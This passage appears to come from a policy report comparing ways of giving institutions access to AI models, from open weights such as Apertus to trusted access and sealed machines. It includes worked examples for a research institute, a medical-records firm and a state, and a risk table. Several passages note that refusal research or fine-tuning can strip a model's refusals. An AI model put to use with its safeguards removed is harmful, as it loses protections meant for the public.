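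Apertus, a Swiss public model, suits this work particularly well. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed it with the national supercomputing centre. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, they publish its training data, code and methods as well as its weights, and the model comes in sizes of 8 and 70 billion weights. Most open-weight models come without their training data. With Apertus, a researcher who finds where the network stores a fact can also look up the training documents it came from. DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that version 1.5, from July 2026, handles images and sound and can take in 262,144 tokens at once.

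Apertus is weaker than the leading models. It passed four million downloads in its first year, but *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. This is a scientific problem for the institute, because researchers can't learn much about how a model follows a long plan by studying one that can't. They should therefore repeat important experiments on a larger open-weight model. They can do this remotely through the National Deep Inference Fabric, the American service described earlier.

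Running the experiment where the model is also avoids moving a lot of data. Take a network with 80 layers that passes 8,192 numbers from each layer to the next, at two bytes per number. The values for a single token take up

80 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 1.3 million bytes,

so a text of a million tokens would produce 1.3 terabytes. Sending that over a one-gigabit connection would take almost three hours. It is much quicker to send a short program to the model and get back a summary.

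The institute's copy of Apertus adds almost no risk of theft or misuse, because anyone can download the same file. Versions that the institute alters might add risk. A researcher studying refusals may produce a model that no longer refuses, and one studying data filtering may restore knowledge that a developer had removed. The institute should keep such versions where visitors can't copy them, delete them when the project ends, and have somebody outside the project review any plan to publish them. It should also finish each study on the version it started with. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that the next major version is due in the first quarter of 2027, and researchers may be tempted to switch to it partway through a study.

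The arrangement is failing if most findings do not hold on the larger model, or if nobody knows how many altered copies exist. A visitor's account that still works after they have left is an early warning of the same carelessness.

If the institute publishes a better way to locate refusals, attackers could use it to remove them. The risk to the public is small as long as ordinary fine-tuning removes refusals cheaply. The institute and its funders bear a larger risk, because years of work on open models may not apply to the leading closed ones. If the remote service closed or stopped admitting foreigners, the researchers would lose time but could rent processors and run the same public models themselves.

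### A twenty-person firm with medical records

The firm in this example summarises patient records for 40 clinics, each sending 50 records a day. The average record is 5,000 tokens long, and the average summary is 500. The law requires the records to stay in the country but allows a contractor there to process them. The firm has no security specialist. A clinician reads every summary, and the model doesn't recommend treatment.

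The data rule excludes a foreign chat service. The firm could buy its own machine, since the larger Apertus model takes up 140 GB and would fit on two 80 GB processors for about $50,000. But it doesn't have the staff to guard the records and keep the machine running. Renting an open-weight model from a host in the country is the better choice.

Switzerland already has such a market. Phoeniqs, a cloud company, runs Apertus 1.5 in Zurich and Basel and recommends it to closely regulated industries such as health care and finance, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*. That recommendation is a sales pitch. The firm doesn't have to depend on one seller, however, because Blick counts more than ten companies that offer the model. DCOD reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to outsiders, and that medical researchers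 are building on it. These uses suggest that people trust it with confidential text, but they don't establish that it can summarise a patient's record accurately.

The firm has to test that itself. Suppose clinicians compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with the full records and find no serious mistake. By the 3/*n* rule, the true error rate could still be 1%, which at 2,000 records a day means 20 dangerous summaries. To be fairly confident of fewer than one a day, the firm needs

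3 ÷ (1 ÷ 2,000) = 6,000

checks without a serious mistake. If a check takes five minutes and every clinic does five a day, this costs each clinic 25 minutes a day for six working weeks. Until then, clinicians should go on working from the full record. If the checks reveal serious mistakes, the firm should keep the model for tasks where a mistake does less harm, such as sorting documents by date.

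The contract with the host should contain at least these terms:

- The host processes and stores the records only in the country, deletes them after an agreed time and never trains on them.
- It reports a suspected leak within 24 hours.
- It doesn't change the model, or how coarsely it compresses the weights, until the firm has repeated its tests.
- The firm may send its own testers or rely on a recent independent audit.

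The firm should also check its own software for hidden model changes. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to examine model aliases, routing rules and fallback behaviour, because a program set to use "the latest version" may switch models without anyone noticing. For this firm, a fallback to a foreign model would send patient records abroad.

A rise in clinicians' corrections is the best warning sign. If the share of summaries they correct goes from 2% to 4%, the model, the records or the software has probably changed. The firm should also worry if the host can't say who has opened the stored records, or if a trial move to another host takes more than a week.

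Patients bear the risk of a leak or a mistake that a clinician overlooks. The firm and the host may owe them compensation, but one large leak could bankrupt a twenty-person firm, so the clinics should require the firm to carry insurance. The danger of losing the model itself is small, although the host can still fail or raise its price.

### What would reverse the choices

None of the three recipients holds secret weights, but new facts could make a different arrangement better.

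| New fact | State | Institute | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open model is as capable as the hosted one | Make it the analysts' main tool | Study it instead of seeking access to a closed model | Adopt it if a domestic host offers it and it passes the tests |
| The provider's government may cut access | Move urgent work to the state's own servers beforehand | Copy programs and results out of the foreign remote service | Little change, unless the host depends on a foreign model |
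| The recipient can't secure its site | Put restricted records in a better-protected regional site | Make altered models only on a supervised outside machine | Keep no records on office computers; replace a host that fails its audit |
| Tests show serious biological or cyber capability | Keep the model under trusted access and ask its developer to delay publication | Use supervised sessions and don't train dangerous skills into local copies | Choose a weaker model, since summaries need neither skill |

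The state can test an open model on its own software by running it alongside the hosted model on the same five systems for a month. Suppose its analysts confirm 40 flaws found by the hosted model and 36 found by the open one, with 30 found by both. The state would miss six flaws without the open model and ten without the hosted one, so it should keep both until one finds almost nothing that the other misses.

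The state can't expect a warning before a cut-off or a full explanation of it. Anthropic said the June directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The Next Web reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that when Fable 5 came back on 1 July, the company limited use to half the normal weekly allowance until 7 July. Users went without full service for nearly four weeks, so the state's reserve has to last at least a month.

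The state may want a sealed copy if it needs a much better model for tax and health records than any it can download. It should ask for one only after moving the machine to a site at level 3 or above. The developer should still refuse if tests show that the model could help somebody build a biological weapon, because work on tax and health records doesn't require that ability.

If tests show a danger only after a model is published, a ministry that deletes its copy loses the tool while others still have it. The institute is an exception because it may create a version more dangerous than the public one.

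### The cost of refusing access

A provider that refuses all three recipients avoids some misuse, but they still need a model. The analysts would find fewer flaws, and residents would be less safe. In July 2026, Gunnarsson's *Skynet langt undan en íslensk stjórnvöld þurfa að vera undirbúin* quoted the computer scientist Hafsteinn Einarsson as saying that Iceland's government should work with larger nations to get access to such models and protect its infrastructure. A state that can only get access through a bigger partner depends on both that partner and the provider.

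Refused applicants may also go elsewhere. When the EU had no access to Mythos, OpenAI offered it GPT-5.5. On the hardest cyber tasks of Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%, according to Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue*. Anthropic's restriction did little to keep that level of ability from the EU. A smaller state may not get such an offer, but it could use an open-weight model, whose developer can't see or stop misuse. Hugging Face used one when American models refused to help it deal with a break-in.

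The United Arab Emirates has taken a more expensive route. Its Cyber Security Council and the company Open Innovation AI have built their own cyber model, which organisations can run on private sites. Al Bayan's *إطلاق نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي متقدم للأمن السيبراني خلال «جيسيك»* repeats the makers' description but gives no independent test results. Few states of three million people could pay for such a project, and a weak national model might give a state's defenders false confidence.

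A provider is likely to refuse too often, because it gets the blame if an approved user causes harm but seldom if a hospital it turned away is hacked. Before refusing, it should ask what the applicant will use instead. Offering fewer logins, a narrower list of systems or a session with a vetted operator would often be safer than a refusal that leads the applicant to use a model nobody monitors.

### Residual risk by form of access

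The ratings below are judgements of how the forms of access compare with one another for a model with strong cyber abilities. They leave out the medical firm's main worries, leaked records and wrong answers, because these depend mostly on the host and the task.

| Form of access | Weight theft | Misuse | Copying through answers | Loss of access | Unequal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat or programming interface | Low: the weights stay at the provider's sites | Medium: anyone can apply, but the provider can filter and block | High: copiers can hide among millions of accounts | High: the provider or its government can end the service | Medium: many can use it, but filters also stop some defenders |
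| Trusted access | Low: users never receive the file | Medium: users are few, but they have stronger abilities and may share logins | Low: the provider can watch each customer closely | High: one order can exclude every foreign user | High: attackers may target those who don't qualify |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Low: the altered model stays with the provider | Medium: training can weaken refusals, but the provider can delete the result | Medium: customers are easier to identify, but their answers can still train a rival | High: the customer's own variant disappears with the service | Medium: it helps only customers in countries the provider serves |
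| Sealed machine | Medium: the owner of the building has months to attack it, and each site adds risk | Medium: filters stay on, but the developer can't read suspicious requests | Medium: the machine can cap answers, but the developer can't see patterns in them | Medium: it may need regular approval, and always needs repairs | High: few recipients can pay for one and guard it |
| Licensed copy | High: a readable file sits at a site that may be weaker than the developer's | High: the recipient can remove safeguards unseen | Low: a dishonest recipient would simply copy the file | Low: the copy keeps working, though updates may stop | High: the developer approves only a few organisations |
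| Open weights | None: the file is already public | High: nobody can filter or withdraw every copy | Low: a copier can download the model instead | Low: existing copies survive, but a successor may stay closed | Medium: anyone may use it, but only those with machines and staff can run it |
| Refusal | Low: no new site holds the weights | Medium: the applicant may turn to an unmonitored model | Low: the applicant gets no answers to collect | High: the applicant has no access from the start | High: the applicant faces the same attackers with weaker tools |
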